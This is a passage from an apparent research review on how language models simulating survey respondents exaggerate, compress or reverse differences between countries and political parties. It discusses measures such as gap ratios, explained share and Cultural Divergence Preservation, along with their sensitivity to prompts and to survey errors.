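The share was lower in Arabic than in English mostly because of the language of the questions. In a version that mixed the languages, asking the questions in Arabic lowered the share by about 30 points, while describing the respondent in Arabic lowered it by about 4. For example, JEV's Saudi respondents agreed more than its American ones that employees should never break an organization's rules, but only in English. The questions have only one official Arabic translation, so the cause could be Arabic in general or this particular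 wording.

Arabic alone didn't produce Saudi values either. Like Vicario and colleagues, Asseri and Asseri tried changing only the language, without describing a respondent. JEV's scores then moved in the Saudi direction on only one of the six dimensions, individualism, compared with three or four in the other formats.

### A second set of Saudi scores

Asseri and Asseri repeated the comparison using Saudi scores that Shihanah Almutairi, Michael Heller and Dorothy Yen published in 2021, from the same 2013 questionnaire. The English share rises to 104% and the discrepancy to 69%. The overall result therefore changes little, but the results for individual values change a great deal. The next table gives JEV's gap ratio in English for each dimension.

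| Dimension | Against Hofstede's Saudi scores | Against the 2021 Saudi scores |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Individualism | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| Masculinity | Almost no measured gap | Reversed |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Long-term orientation | Reversed | Almost no measured gap |
| Indulgence | 2.70 | 0.80 |

The 2021 scores put Saudis 54 points below Americans on indulgence instead of 16, so JEV now slightly compresses the difference it had exaggerated most. Individualism becomes the clearest exaggeration. Masculinity becomes the reversed dimension, because the 2021 scores put Saudis 19 points lower than Americans and JEV put them about 10 points higher. On long-term orientation, the 2021 scores differ by only one point, so JEV's 33-point gap is no longer a reversal, but it is still JEV's largest error. JEV exaggerates, compresses and reverses differences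 between the two countries with either set of scores, but which values it gets wrong in each way depends heavily on which Saudi respondents it is compared with.

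## Why do simulated populations look like caricatures?

Simulated populations look like caricatures mainly because the people within each group are too alike. Their country or party can then account for much of the variation in their answers, even if the groups' averages are too close together. For American political parties, models also put the averages too far apart, which makes the caricature stronger.

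### A smaller gap that matters more

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a question on a ten-point scale, and a model simulates both of them.

| | Average, group A | Average, group B | Standard deviation within each group | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 14% |
| Simulation | 5.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

The gap ratio is 0.5, so the model compresses the difference between the groups. But the explained share, the part of all variation that goes with group membership, more than triples. For two equal groups with a gap of *g* and a standard deviation of *s* within each, it is

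(*g*/2)² / ((*g*/2)² + *s*²).

This gives 1/(1 + 6.25), or 14%, for the people and 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25), or 50%, for the simulation. The simulation halved the gap between the groups but cut the spread within them to a fifth, so the gap measured in standard deviations grew from 0.8 to 2. If each group's answers follow a bell curve, guessing "group B" for every answer above 6 and "group A" for every answer below it would be right about 66% of the time for the real people and 84% for the simulated ones.

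So the same set of answers can show compression in a study of averages and caricature in a study of whole populations. The explained share isn't enough by itself either. If the simulated standard deviation had been 1.25, the share would have been 14%, the same as among the real people, even though the model would have halved both the difference between the groups and the disagreement within them.

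*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured how much disagreement models lose when they simulate people. Models received descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries. In about 60 words, each description covered the person's age, sex, country, religion and general outlook. The models then answered six other questions as those people. Ten of the models had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Their answers within a country had 58% to 87% of the standard deviation of real people's answers. Answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the only model without post-training, varied too much, at 122%.

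The explained share rises only when a model shrinks the spread within groups by a larger proportion than it shrinks the gap between them, so losing some spread doesn't always produce a caricature. If the model in the example had halved the gap but kept 60% of the spread, the share would have fallen to 10%.

One reason is that models often give a best guess for each person, and best guesses vary less than people do. In the example, the total variance among the real people is 7.25, of which group membership accounts for 1. Suppose the rest of each person's description, such as their age and religion, accounts for another 1, and nothing in the description predicts the remaining 5.25. A perfect guesser would give each person the average answer of everyone who fits their description. The gap between the groups would be right, but the variance of the guesses would be only 2, half of it due to group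 membership. So even a model with perfect knowledge would produce a caricature if it answered this way.

### Cultural Divergence Preservation

In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure that uses whole distributions of answers. For each question, they average the countries' distributions with equal weight, then measure each country's distance from that average with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no answers. The mean over all countries and questions is the Cultural Divergence. Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP) is the Cultural Divergence of the simulated answers as a percentage of that of the human answers. Chae and colleagues call a result below 100% flattening and one above 100% caricature.

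They tested four open-weight models on six World Values Survey questions in Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. The questions cover respect for authority, happiness, trust, abortion, petitions and national pride. Each model simulated 300 respondents per country in three ways:

- Plain cultural prompting gave all 300 the same instruction, to answer as "an average human being" from the country.
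- Short personas started from one-line character descriptions, which a model assigned to the country and expanded into profiles.
- Detailed personas listed about 25 attributes, including education, income, religion, personality and hobbies.

| Model | Plain cultural prompting | Short personas | Detailed personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 289% | 99% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 461% | 68% | 28% |
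| Qwen 3.5 27B | 439% | 61% | 27% |
| Llama 2 13B | 184% | 44% | 14% |

A 50-question personality test, run only for Argentina, Australia and India, gave the same order. Across both questionnaires, CDP ranged from 184% to 501% with plain cultural prompting and from 14% to 59% with detailed personas. So the same model can seem to multiply cultural differences or nearly erase them, depending on how the researcher describes the respondents.

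These percentages look more dramatic than the differences behind them because CDP grows roughly with the square of a difference, as the Jensen–Shannon divergence does when distributions are similar. When Chae and colleagues moved every country's distribution in the human data 20% of the way toward the average, making each difference 0.8 times its real size, CDP fell to 62%, close to 0.8², or 64%. When they made the differences 1.5 times as large, CDP rose to 254%, compared with 225% for an exact square. The square root of CDP therefore roughly indicates how large the differences are in the shares of people choosing each answer. By this conversion, 14% means that the differences were about 0.4 times their real size, and 501% means that they were a little over twice their real size.

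Near-identical answers within each country also raise CDP, even when the averages are close together. In the earlier example, suppose half of simulated group A answers 5 and half answers 6, while half of group B answers 6 and half answers 7. The averages are 5.5 and 6.5 and both standard deviations are 0.5, as in the table. The Cultural Divergence is 0.156, compared with about 0.028 for the real groups if their answers follow a bell curve. CDP is therefore about 550%, which counts as a strong caricature even though the model halved the gap between the averages.

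In the extreme case, everyone within each simulated country gives the same answer. If everyone in one country answers 5 and everyone in the other answers 6, the Cultural Divergence is 0.31, about 14 times the average of 0.022 that Chae and colleagues found for real people in their six countries. It would still be 0.31 if the answers were 1 and 10, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence treats answers as unordered categories.

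This probably explains much of the result for plain cultural prompting. All 300 simulated Kenyans received the same prompt, so they could differ only through randomness in the model's output. A model that gives nearly the same answer 300 times may be describing the average Kenyan sensibly, as it was prompted to, but its answers are a bad simulation of 300 Kenyans. CDP can't distinguish this effect from a real exaggeration of the gap between averages.

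CDP doesn't depend on the direction of differences either. If a model swapped the answers of Germans and Indians, its score wouldn't change. Chae and colleagues therefore advise against using CDP as a general measure of quality, and suggest also checking whether the simulated countries come in the right order.

They also found that ordinary closeness scores barely change when cultural differences are lost. Detailed personas came closest to the real distributions in six of the eight combinations of model and questionnaire, but had the lowest CDP in all eight. Replacing every country's real answers with the six-country average would erase all the differences, yet the error, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, would be only 0.022. The simulations' median error was 0.235, more than ten times as large. A method can therefore easily get the best closeness score while giving every country the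 same realistic spread of answers.

The low scores for detailed personas are partly due to the method. Chae and colleagues drew the attributes from one fixed list for all countries, so simulated Kenyans and simulated Germans had the same mix of religions, incomes and political leanings. Real Kenyans and Germans differ in these ways, and these differences are associated with some of the difference in their values. Personas that match each country's population might give quite different results. The models were also small or old, all the prompts were in English, and six questions are too few to represent a culture's values.

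### When a label explains too much

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares simulated and real survey respondents, using the explained share as its main measure. The study used ten questions asked between 2016 and 2024 in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and 16 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries. Chen, Zhu and Zheng gave four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) the demographic profiles of real respondents and asked how each person would answer.

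The largest distortions were political. Americans' political views explain about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation and up to 67% of the simulated variation. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, so someone who relied on the simulation would greatly overestimate the political divide on this question.

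Typical distortions were much smaller. When the models gave a single answer per person, the median difference between the simulated and real explained shares was 3 to 8 percentage points for the American questions and 3 to 14 for the World Values Survey. Larger models did no better. Llama 3.3 70B exceeded the real share by more than Llama 3.1 8B did in both surveys, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded it by more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

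Some excess is unavoidable when a model gives one best guess per person, but that can't explain all of it. Chen and colleagues also asked for a probability for each answer, which lets a model express how much people with the same profile disagree. On the World Values Survey, this reduced Llama 3.3 70B's median excess from 14 points to 5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed at about 10.

The models relied too heavily on demographic profiles but didn't use them well. On the World Values Survey, their single answers matched the real person's answer 17% to 25% of the time. A lookup table that gave each person the most common answer among real people with similar demographics was right 39% of the time.

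Chen and colleagues then asked what would happen if a company or a government used simulated respondents to decide which segment of the population to target. For each question, they calculated the share of each segment that answered at the high end of the scale. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest shares. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers.

| | United States | World Values Survey |
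|---|---|---|
| Median simulated gap, as a multiple of the real gap | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Cases in which the model picked the wrong top segment | 50% | 72% |

Across the four models, the median simulated gap was 1.3 to 4.1 times the real one in the American survey and 2.0 to 4.7 times in the World Values Survey. Models also produced divisions that hardly exist among real people. In 28% of the World Values Survey cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and up to 41% for other models, real segments differed by at most 10 percentage points but simulated ones differed by at least 25. On whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for people, education groups differed by less than 5 points in reality and by 74 points in the simulation.

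These numbers partly reflect small samples. The real shares come from the full surveys, but the simulated shares come from only about 100 simulated people per question. With few people in each segment, the highest and lowest shares will be far apart by chance. For example, if there were ten segments of five people, and everyone were equally likely to answer high or low, the gap would average about 66 points. The paper's confidence intervals don't remove this problem, because Chen and colleagues calculated them by resampling the same simulated people.

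The problem is most serious for comparisons between countries, because with 100 people from 63 countries, most countries have only one or two people. The paper reports an excess for nearly all of "32 question–country combinations", but 16 questions can give only 16 such combinations, so this count must include other groupings. But small samples can't explain the political results, because with seven political categories and about 100 people, chance alone would produce an explained share of about 6%, far below 60% or 67%.

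A model can easily target the wrong segment when the real segments are nearly tied, but the mistake then does little harm. The invented divisions are more worrying because they could lead someone to design separate policies or products for groups that want the same thing.

### Republicans and Democrats

With political parties, both the gap and the spread contribute to the caricature. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) simulated respondents from three American surveys on topics such as climate policy, abortion and federal spending. The prompts gave each person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table gives the simulated results as multiples of the real ones. The ranges cover all three surveys, except for GPT-6.1-Sol, which was tested on only one.

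| Model | Gap between parties | Standard deviation within parties | Share explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1.4–1.8 | 0.83–0.91 | 2.5–3.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1.6–1.8 | 0.56–0.63 | 3.2–4.3 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 2.2 | 0.41 | 7.6 |

Differences of this size don't arise by chance. When Bang and colleagues compared two samples of real people, the party gaps were within 9% of each other and the explained shares within 20%.

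All three models exaggerated the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican. The gap ratios are similar to those that Graham, Nosek and Haidt found when people answered moral questions as a typical liberal or conservative. For Qwen, the larger gap accounts for most of the caricature. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the smaller spread within parties matters about as much as the larger gap. On the survey that all three models took, GPT-6.1-Sol's gap was 2.2 times as large as the real one, and the real spread within parties was 2.4 times as large as the model's. Together, these made its gap 5.4 times as large as the real one when measured in standard deviations.

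GPT-6.1-Sol is the newest and strongest of the three models, but its poor result may partly reflect how it was tested. It answered all the questions for each simulated person in a single reply, while the other models answered them one at a time. Seeing its earlier answers may have led it to make each person more consistent.

The models also exaggerate how closely people's opinions on different issues are related. Knowing what a real American thinks about climate policy tells you only a little about their views on veterans' health care. In the simulations, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people. Political scientists have long found that most citizens form opinions issue by issue and only the most politically engaged hold a consistent set. Bang and colleagues conclude that the models simulate a population of ideologues.

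### The right direction with the wrong size

A caricature can still be useful if it gets the direction of group differences right. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, using the Baltimore Area Survey, which covers the city of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They gave GPT-4.1 the profile and previous answers (258 questions in all) of each of the 1,271 people who took the 2025 survey, and had it answer 22 questions planned for 2026. They publicly registered the predictions before anyone had answered the 2026 survey, so the model couldn't have memorized the results.

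The table shows how often the model correctly predicted which of two groups would give higher answers. It also shows the average size of the differences, ignoring direction, over the 21 questions for which Bafna and colleagues could make the comparison. These averages are calculated from their published results for each question. The last two columns are approximate because the published variances are rounded.

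| Groups | Direction right | Predicted, in standard deviations | Real, in standard deviations | Predicted, on a 100-point scale | Real, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and county residents | 86% | 0.45 | 0.29 | 11 | 9 |
| Black and White residents | 86% | 0.41 | 0.31 | 10 | 9 |
| Full-time workers and the unemployed | 71% | 0.72 | 0.32 | 18 | 10 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 52% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 3 | 5 |

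The simulated differences between Black and White residents were close to the right size on the answer scale, but about a third too large in standard deviations, because the simulated residents' answers varied too little. Their average variance was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 among real residents. For example, 85% of simulated residents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real residents, and every simulated resident said they never cycled.

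The model was much worse at predicting which questions would divide people most. Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of the difference, ignoring its direction. The predicted and real rankings were clearly related only for the comparison between city and county residents, with a correlation of 0.48. For the other comparisons, the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.12.

Politics was also the exception on direction, where the model did little better than chance. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because conservatives and liberals in Baltimore hardly differ on subjects such as open windows and local shops. When the researchers split the real respondents into two random halves, the questions that divided conservatives from liberals in one half only weakly matched those in the other.

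The prompts may also explain much of the good results for the other groups. A model given 258 of a person's previous answers can rely less on their race or address. The simulations that Chen and colleagues tested were given only a few demographic facts. The questions were also mostly about daily life in one city, so the results are weak evidence about values in different countries.

Some evidence suggests that models also get the direction of national differences right more often than not. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), changing only the country in the prompt moved the average answers to European Social Survey questions in the right direction 72% of the time, not counting very small differences. The predicted changes correlated at 0.66 with the real differences between countries.

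The sizes of national differences are less dependable. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) averaged six models' answers to 60 questions for people in 12 countries and compared the share choosing each option with real surveys. Errors that are the same in two countries don't affect the difference between them, but many of the models' errors were unequal. The average error therefore fell only from 20 percentage points for single countries to 17 for differences between countries. Of more than 14,000 comparisons between countries, 32% were clearly off by more than 10 points and 20% were clearly within 10 points. The rest were too uncertain to classify.

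### Adding randomness

Making the model's answers more random doesn't restore the kind of disagreement that real people have. In the example at the start of this section, adding random variation until the simulated standard deviation reached 2.5 would lower the explained share from 50% to about 4%, far below the real 14%, because the gap between the groups would still be half its real size.

Changing the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, sometimes hardly changes the spread of answers. Ziaei raised it from 0 to 1 for a model that had been trained further on World Values Survey answers. Only 3.7% of the model's answers changed, and the standard deviation within countries rose from 50% to 51% of the real one. After the extra training, the model gave one answer nearly all the probability for each person, so sampling rarely picked another.

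Bang and colleagues found that raising the temperature, asking the model to avoid stereotypes or adding life stories made Qwen's simulated opinions less tightly correlated, but also made each simulated person less consistent. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, 8.1% of their answers moved to the other side of the scale. With these remedies, 15% to 18% of the simulated people's answers did. A researcher who surveyed the simulated people twice would therefore see opinions change about twice as fast as they really do.

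Real people have lasting disagreements with their party, so Bang and colleagues gave each simulated person stable differences instead. They randomly assigned everyone a level of interest in politics and priorities among six values. Those less interested in politics were also randomly assigned some departures from their party's usual positions. One simulated strong Democrat, for example, rarely follows politics and is somewhat more conservative on climate policy than most people with similar politics. The researchers then adjusted the answers to match published survey results for each party.

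With this method, Qwen's simulated people changed sides in 7.4% of cases, slightly less often than real people, and the correlations between their opinions on unrelated issues were about 10% too high. For ordinary demographic personas with similar consistency and the same adjustment, the correlations were 66% too high. The gap between the parties matched the survey results, but only because the adjustment forced it to. The method therefore makes a simulated population more realistic but does not make the model better at estimating how far apart the groups are.

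## Do the results depend on the prompt and the survey?

The size of a simulated gap depends considerably on how researchers word the prompt and which survey they compare the answers with. The gap's direction varies less, at least when the real difference between countries is large. But some of the most striking results about prompts come from tests that never named a country, and a prompt change that shifts a model's answers doesn't always change the gap between two countries.

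### Formats and option order

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that changing the format of survey questions often shifted models' answers by more than the standard deviation between people in 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions with four answer options each. They listed the options in ascending or descending order and asked for either the number of an option or its text.

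A shift of 0.114 is smaller than it sounds, because it is only about a third of a step between neighboring options. A model that moves one step in the same direction on a third of the questions shifts by about that much on average.

The tone of the prompt can also change the results. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* tests 12 models on the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, using 30 versions of the instructions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, more than half the distance between Finland and Jordan, but moved Qwen 2.5 3B by only 0.1. For 42% of model-question pairs, the noise from wording and random sampling exceeded the spread between models. This makes it hard to rank models by their culture, but the comparison didn't cover differences between simulated countries.

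If a format shifts the model's answers for every country by the same amount, the gap between countries doesn't change. Suppose a model answers 8 for Sweden and 3 for Nigeria on the divorce question. If reversing the options lowers both answers by a point, the gap is still 5. If it raises the Nigerian answer to 5 and leaves the Swedish answer at 8, the gap falls to 3.

There is some evidence that the effects don't cancel. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) had five models answer the ten map questions as a person from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. With the answer options in reverse order, GPT-4o's agreement with the survey fell from 80% to 40% for Bangladesh but stayed at 40% for the United States. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 70% to 40% for Germany and rose from 40% to 60% for Bangladesh. Each question counts for 10 percentage points and the models' answers were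 partly random, so some of these changes could be due to chance. The scores also don't show whether the gaps between countries grew or shrank.

Other results suggest that the prompt matters less. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) compares six prompt templates and finds that the choice of template affects the results much less than whether the simulated country has one culture or several. Asseri and Asseri find that the Saudi–American gap keeps the same overall direction in all eight of their request formats, although its size varies.

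Khan and colleagues also prompted models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. With a prompt that software optimized using half of the survey questions, the ratio fell to 1.94. They conclude that people from another country represent a population better than a culturally prompted model does.

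The higher ratio, 6.14, is hard to reconcile with the other reported figures. A standard deviation of 0.114 implies that two countries typically differ by about 0.16 on a question. The models' answers would then be almost a full point away from people's on a scale only one point wide, while random answers would be about 0.4 away. A mismatch between the scales may have inflated this ratio. The ratio of 1.94 is more believable, but part of it comes from comparing a model's whole-number answers with human averages.

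The answer options can also create a difference. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others when it had to choose between them. Khan and colleagues reproduced this preference with four answer options, but when they added a neutral fifth option, GPT-4o chose it every time. They tested the model's own preferences, not those of simulated people, but a cultural prompt that forces a choice could create differences between groups in the same way.

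### Direct and step-by-step answers

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four small models 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech, without naming a country. He compared direct answers with answers that followed a step-by-step justification. He also compared greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word, with sampling, which allows some randomness. For the English prompts, the table gives the average squared difference from Americans' average answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

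| Model | Direct, greedy | Direct, sampled | Step by step, greedy | Step by step, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

By the same measure, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. So depending only on how Mistral produces its answers, it can seem about as close to Americans as people in some other Western countries are, or more than twice as far from them as Germans are from Iranians. Answering step by step increased the difference in three of the eight comparisons and reduced it in the other five.

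Sampling reduced the difference in all eight. But when Libovický compared whole distributions of answers, sampling made Llama's direct answers look worse, raising the KL divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about sampling by choosing a different measure.

Libovický's results concern how close a model's answers are to those of one country, but greedy decoding could also distort the gap between countries. Even a model that had learned exactly how people answer would give only each country's most common answer. On the divorce question, that would widen the gap between Sweden and Nigeria from 5.7 points to 9. Averaging many sampled answers would avoid this distortion.

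Libovický recommends at least 100 sampled answers, while most earlier studies used between one and ten. A model whose replies hardly vary, such as Claude Opus 4.6 on everyday norms, would need fewer. More samples can't correct a bias that the prompt introduces. Khan and colleagues had models choose one cover letter from each of 600 pairs, written to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before they chose shifted their preferences on long-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but shifted those on power distance by only 0.015.

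### The language or the country's name

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) tested prompt language and cultural prompting together. They gave ten models 24 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and 39 from the World Values Survey, in 11 languages matched to 11 countries. Some prompts used a country's language and asked only for a human perspective. Others also named the nationality, in that language or in English.

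The researchers discarded a version that asked for no perspective at all, because the models sometimes answered as people and sometimes as AI systems. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure very important and sometimes not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need it. This kind of inconsistency can easily affect tests of a model's default values.

The table gives the average correlation with real differences between countries and the spread of answers across countries. The spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged here over the preprint's results for each question (*LLMs and Cultural Values*, 2025).

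| | People | Local language only | Local language, nationality named | English, nationality named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, Hofstede's dimensions | | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Correlation, World Values Survey | | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Spread, ten ethical questions | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Spread, other 29 survey questions | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Changing the language made the models' answers vary between countries, but mostly not as people's answers do. Naming the nationality in English matched the real differences best, and adding the local language made the match worse. Eriksson and colleagues found the opposite for everyday norms, so using a local language does not consistently help or hurt.

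With English prompts, the models' spread was little more than half the human one on ethical questions, such as those about abortion and homosexuality, and slightly too large on the other questions. These errors partly cancel when averaged over all 39 survey questions. The overall spread was 0.18, compared with 0.21 among people, which looks like mild compression.

Some of this contrast comes from the method. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté chose the ethical questions because countries differ a lot on them. Dividing by the mean also makes the spread look smaller when a model is too permissive everywhere. A standard deviation of 2 points gives a spread of 0.5 when the average is 4, but 0.25 when it is 8. The models rated homosexuality as highly justifiable in most settings, so they may compress the differences in points less than the table suggests.

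The models' answers also stayed close to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté had models answer 23 questions as people from each of 11 countries, then correlated each set of answers with the real answers from all 11. With English prompts, the models' answers correlated with those of the intended country at 0.74 to 0.92 for those four countries, but at only 0.20 to 0.48 for the other seven. When the models answered as Indians, their answers correlated at 0.72 with Americans' and at only 0.20 with Indians'. The Chinese models showed the same bias as the American ones.

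The results also depended on the topic. The models reproduced differences between countries best on casual sex, sex before marriage and the importance of religion. They often got the direction of the differences wrong on the importance of politics and of knowing about science.

### Errors in the survey

Survey averages can also be wrong. If a survey measures a wider gap between groups than really exists, an accurate model will seem to compress the gap, and if the survey measures a narrower one, the model will seem to exaggerate it.

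Response styles, such as a national habit of choosing the ends of a scale, can widen or narrow the measured gap between countries. Suppose the real averages in two countries are 7.5 and 3.5 on a ten-point scale, but extreme answering pushes both 20% further from the midpoint, to 7.9 and 3.1. The measured gap is then 4.8 instead of 4, so a model that reproduces the real averages gets a gap ratio of 4/4.8, or 0.83. Whether this counts as the model's error depends on what it was asked to do. A prediction of survey averages should include national habits of answering, but a description of people's values need not.

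People tend to judge themselves against their compatriots, which usually narrows the measured gap between groups. If this halved the gap, an accurate model would have a gap ratio of 2. The problem is probably smaller for the divorce question, which asks people to judge an action, than for questions that ask how much they resemble a description.

Translation can change the question people are answering. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté note that the German version of the World Values Survey describes casual sex as sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, while the Arabic version describes it as sex outside marriage. A difference between German and Arab respondents may therefore partly reflect the two wordings, and a model that answers in English for both groups is given neither of these wordings.

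Researchers can test whether a questionnaire works similarly across countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites studies that found good evidence of this for the short Schwartz questionnaire in the European Social Survey, including evidence that its questions relate to the underlying values in similar ways. But comparing averages also requires that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answer on average, wherever they live.

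Both the survey data and the model responses lack answers on some of the topics where countries differ most. Interviewers for the World Values Survey didn't ask about casual sex or prostitution in Egypt or Iran, or about homosexuality in Egypt. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions of the instructions.

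Convenience samples are another problem. Hofstede's original survey covered 116,000 people in 40 countries, according to *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022), but they all worked for IBM. A large sample doesn't help if a company's employees differ from the general public, especially if they differ more in some countries than in others. The European Social Survey provides weights that adjust for who took part, but weighting can't fully correct for people who refuse to take part because of their values.

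The age of the survey data also matters. The latest completed wave of the World Values Survey ended in 2022, and some published scores are much older. If attitudes have since changed faster in one country than in another, a model that describes the present correctly will not match the gap the survey measured.

Sampling noise makes measured averages more spread out than real ones. Suppose 50 people in each country answer a question, with a standard deviation of 1 point within each country, and the real averages have a standard deviation of 0.3. The sampling error of each average is 1/√50, or 0.14. The measured averages then have an expected standard deviation of about

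√(0.3² + 0.14²) = 0.33,

so a perfect model would get an overall gap ratio of about 0.9. With 1,000 people per country, the ratio would be above 0.99. Sampling noise can therefore explain mild compression in small samples, but not the loss of half the difference between countries.

### Hofstede's missing constant

Hofstede's scores have a further problem, which makes it impossible to say how far a model is from a country. The formula for individualism is

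individualism = 35 × (*m*₄ − *m*₁) + 35 × (*m*₉ − *m*₆) + *C*,

where *m*₄ is the average answer to question 4, and so on. The formulas for the other dimensions have the same form. Researchers choose the constant *C* themselves, usually to bring the scores into a range from 0 to 100, and the constants behind the published country scores are unknown.

Suppose a model's answers give scores of −10 for Saudi Arabia and 60 for the United States with a constant of 0. The published scores are 25 and 91, so the model is 35 points too low for Saudi Arabia and 31 too low for the United States. With a constant of 35, the same answers give 25 and 95, which almost match the published scores.

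The constant cancels out when we subtract one country's score from the other's:

(60 + *C*) − (−10 + *C*) = 70.

The published gap is 66, so the gap ratio is 1.06 whatever the constant.

Rescaling the scores instead can distort the gap between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) normalizes the models' scores to a range from 0 to 100 to match the published ones. Without the constant, individualism can run from −280 to 280. Fitting this range into 100 points would shrink the gap of 70 to 12.5, which would look like severe compression. If these were the only two countries, setting the lowest to 0 and the highest to 100 would widen the gap to 100, which would look like exaggeration.

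Ranking removes the effect of the unknown constants only if researchers rank countries on the same dimension. Kabir and colleagues ranked the six dimensions within each country because they didn't know the constants. But each dimension can have its own constant, so this ranking still depends on them. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté avoid this problem by calculating correlations across countries separately for each dimension.

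Comparing differences between groups removes only the constant and doesn't correct for mismatched samples. According to the manual for Hofstede's questionnaire, scores are comparable only between samples that match on everything except nationality. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of an Italian chef and a Japanese engineer, whose answers can't be used to compare Italy with Japan. In the JEV study, the gap between Saudis and Americans on indulgence is 16 points with one set of Saudi scores and 54 with the other, and mismatched samples may be one reason.

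### Which findings hold up

The finding that models default to Western values is well supported. Under neutral instructions, every model in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* that answered enough questions to be placed on the map fell in the map's self-expressive half, and Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found a similar bias in all 11 languages. The compression of everyday norms is also well supported, since it appeared in four models, in English and in local languages, and is too large to be explained by sampling noise. Several surveys and kinds of prompt support the finding that models perform better on sexual morality than on most other topics.

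Several findings of exaggeration are less robust. Chae and colleagues found exaggeration when they gave every simulated person the same plain instruction, but detailed personas produced the opposite result. GPT-4 nearly tripled the gap in extraversion between Americans and South Koreans only when it answered as both groups in English. The exaggerated gap between American parties appeared in three surveys, but always with prompts that stated each person's party and ideology. JEV's reversed gap on long-term orientation, by contrast, appeared in every format and language and with both sets of Saudi scores, although in one set the measured gap is only one point.

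Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, which would stop them from choosing a format after seeing the results. A study of differences between countries should report at least:

- the exact prompt and answer format, with the gap recalculated for another wording and for reversed options
- the number of replies, how the researchers sampled and combined them, and how often the model refused
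- the simulated and measured gap for each question, including its direction, along with the overall gap ratio and correlation
- the survey's year, sample and question wording, with a margin of error for each measured gap

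## Why does a country's name change the answers as it does?

A country's name seems to give a model one general expectation about the people there, and further details about a person do little to refine it. The source of that expectation is less clear. The model may have learned what people in the country think, or only what others say about them. It may treat whatever sets a group apart as typical of the group. It may also fall back on a default when its training data includes too little text about a society. These explanations predict different errors, and none of them fits all the results.

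### What the name adds

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answer 42 European Social Survey questions. The models answered as 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries. Wang varied how much information about each person the prompt included, then, for each question, correlated the simulated country averages with the real ones. The table gives the median correlation for Qwen, the better model.

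| Information about each person | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Country, gender, age and birth year | 0.52 |
| Full profile of 20 facts, including country | 0.44 |
| Full profile without country or region | 0.34 |

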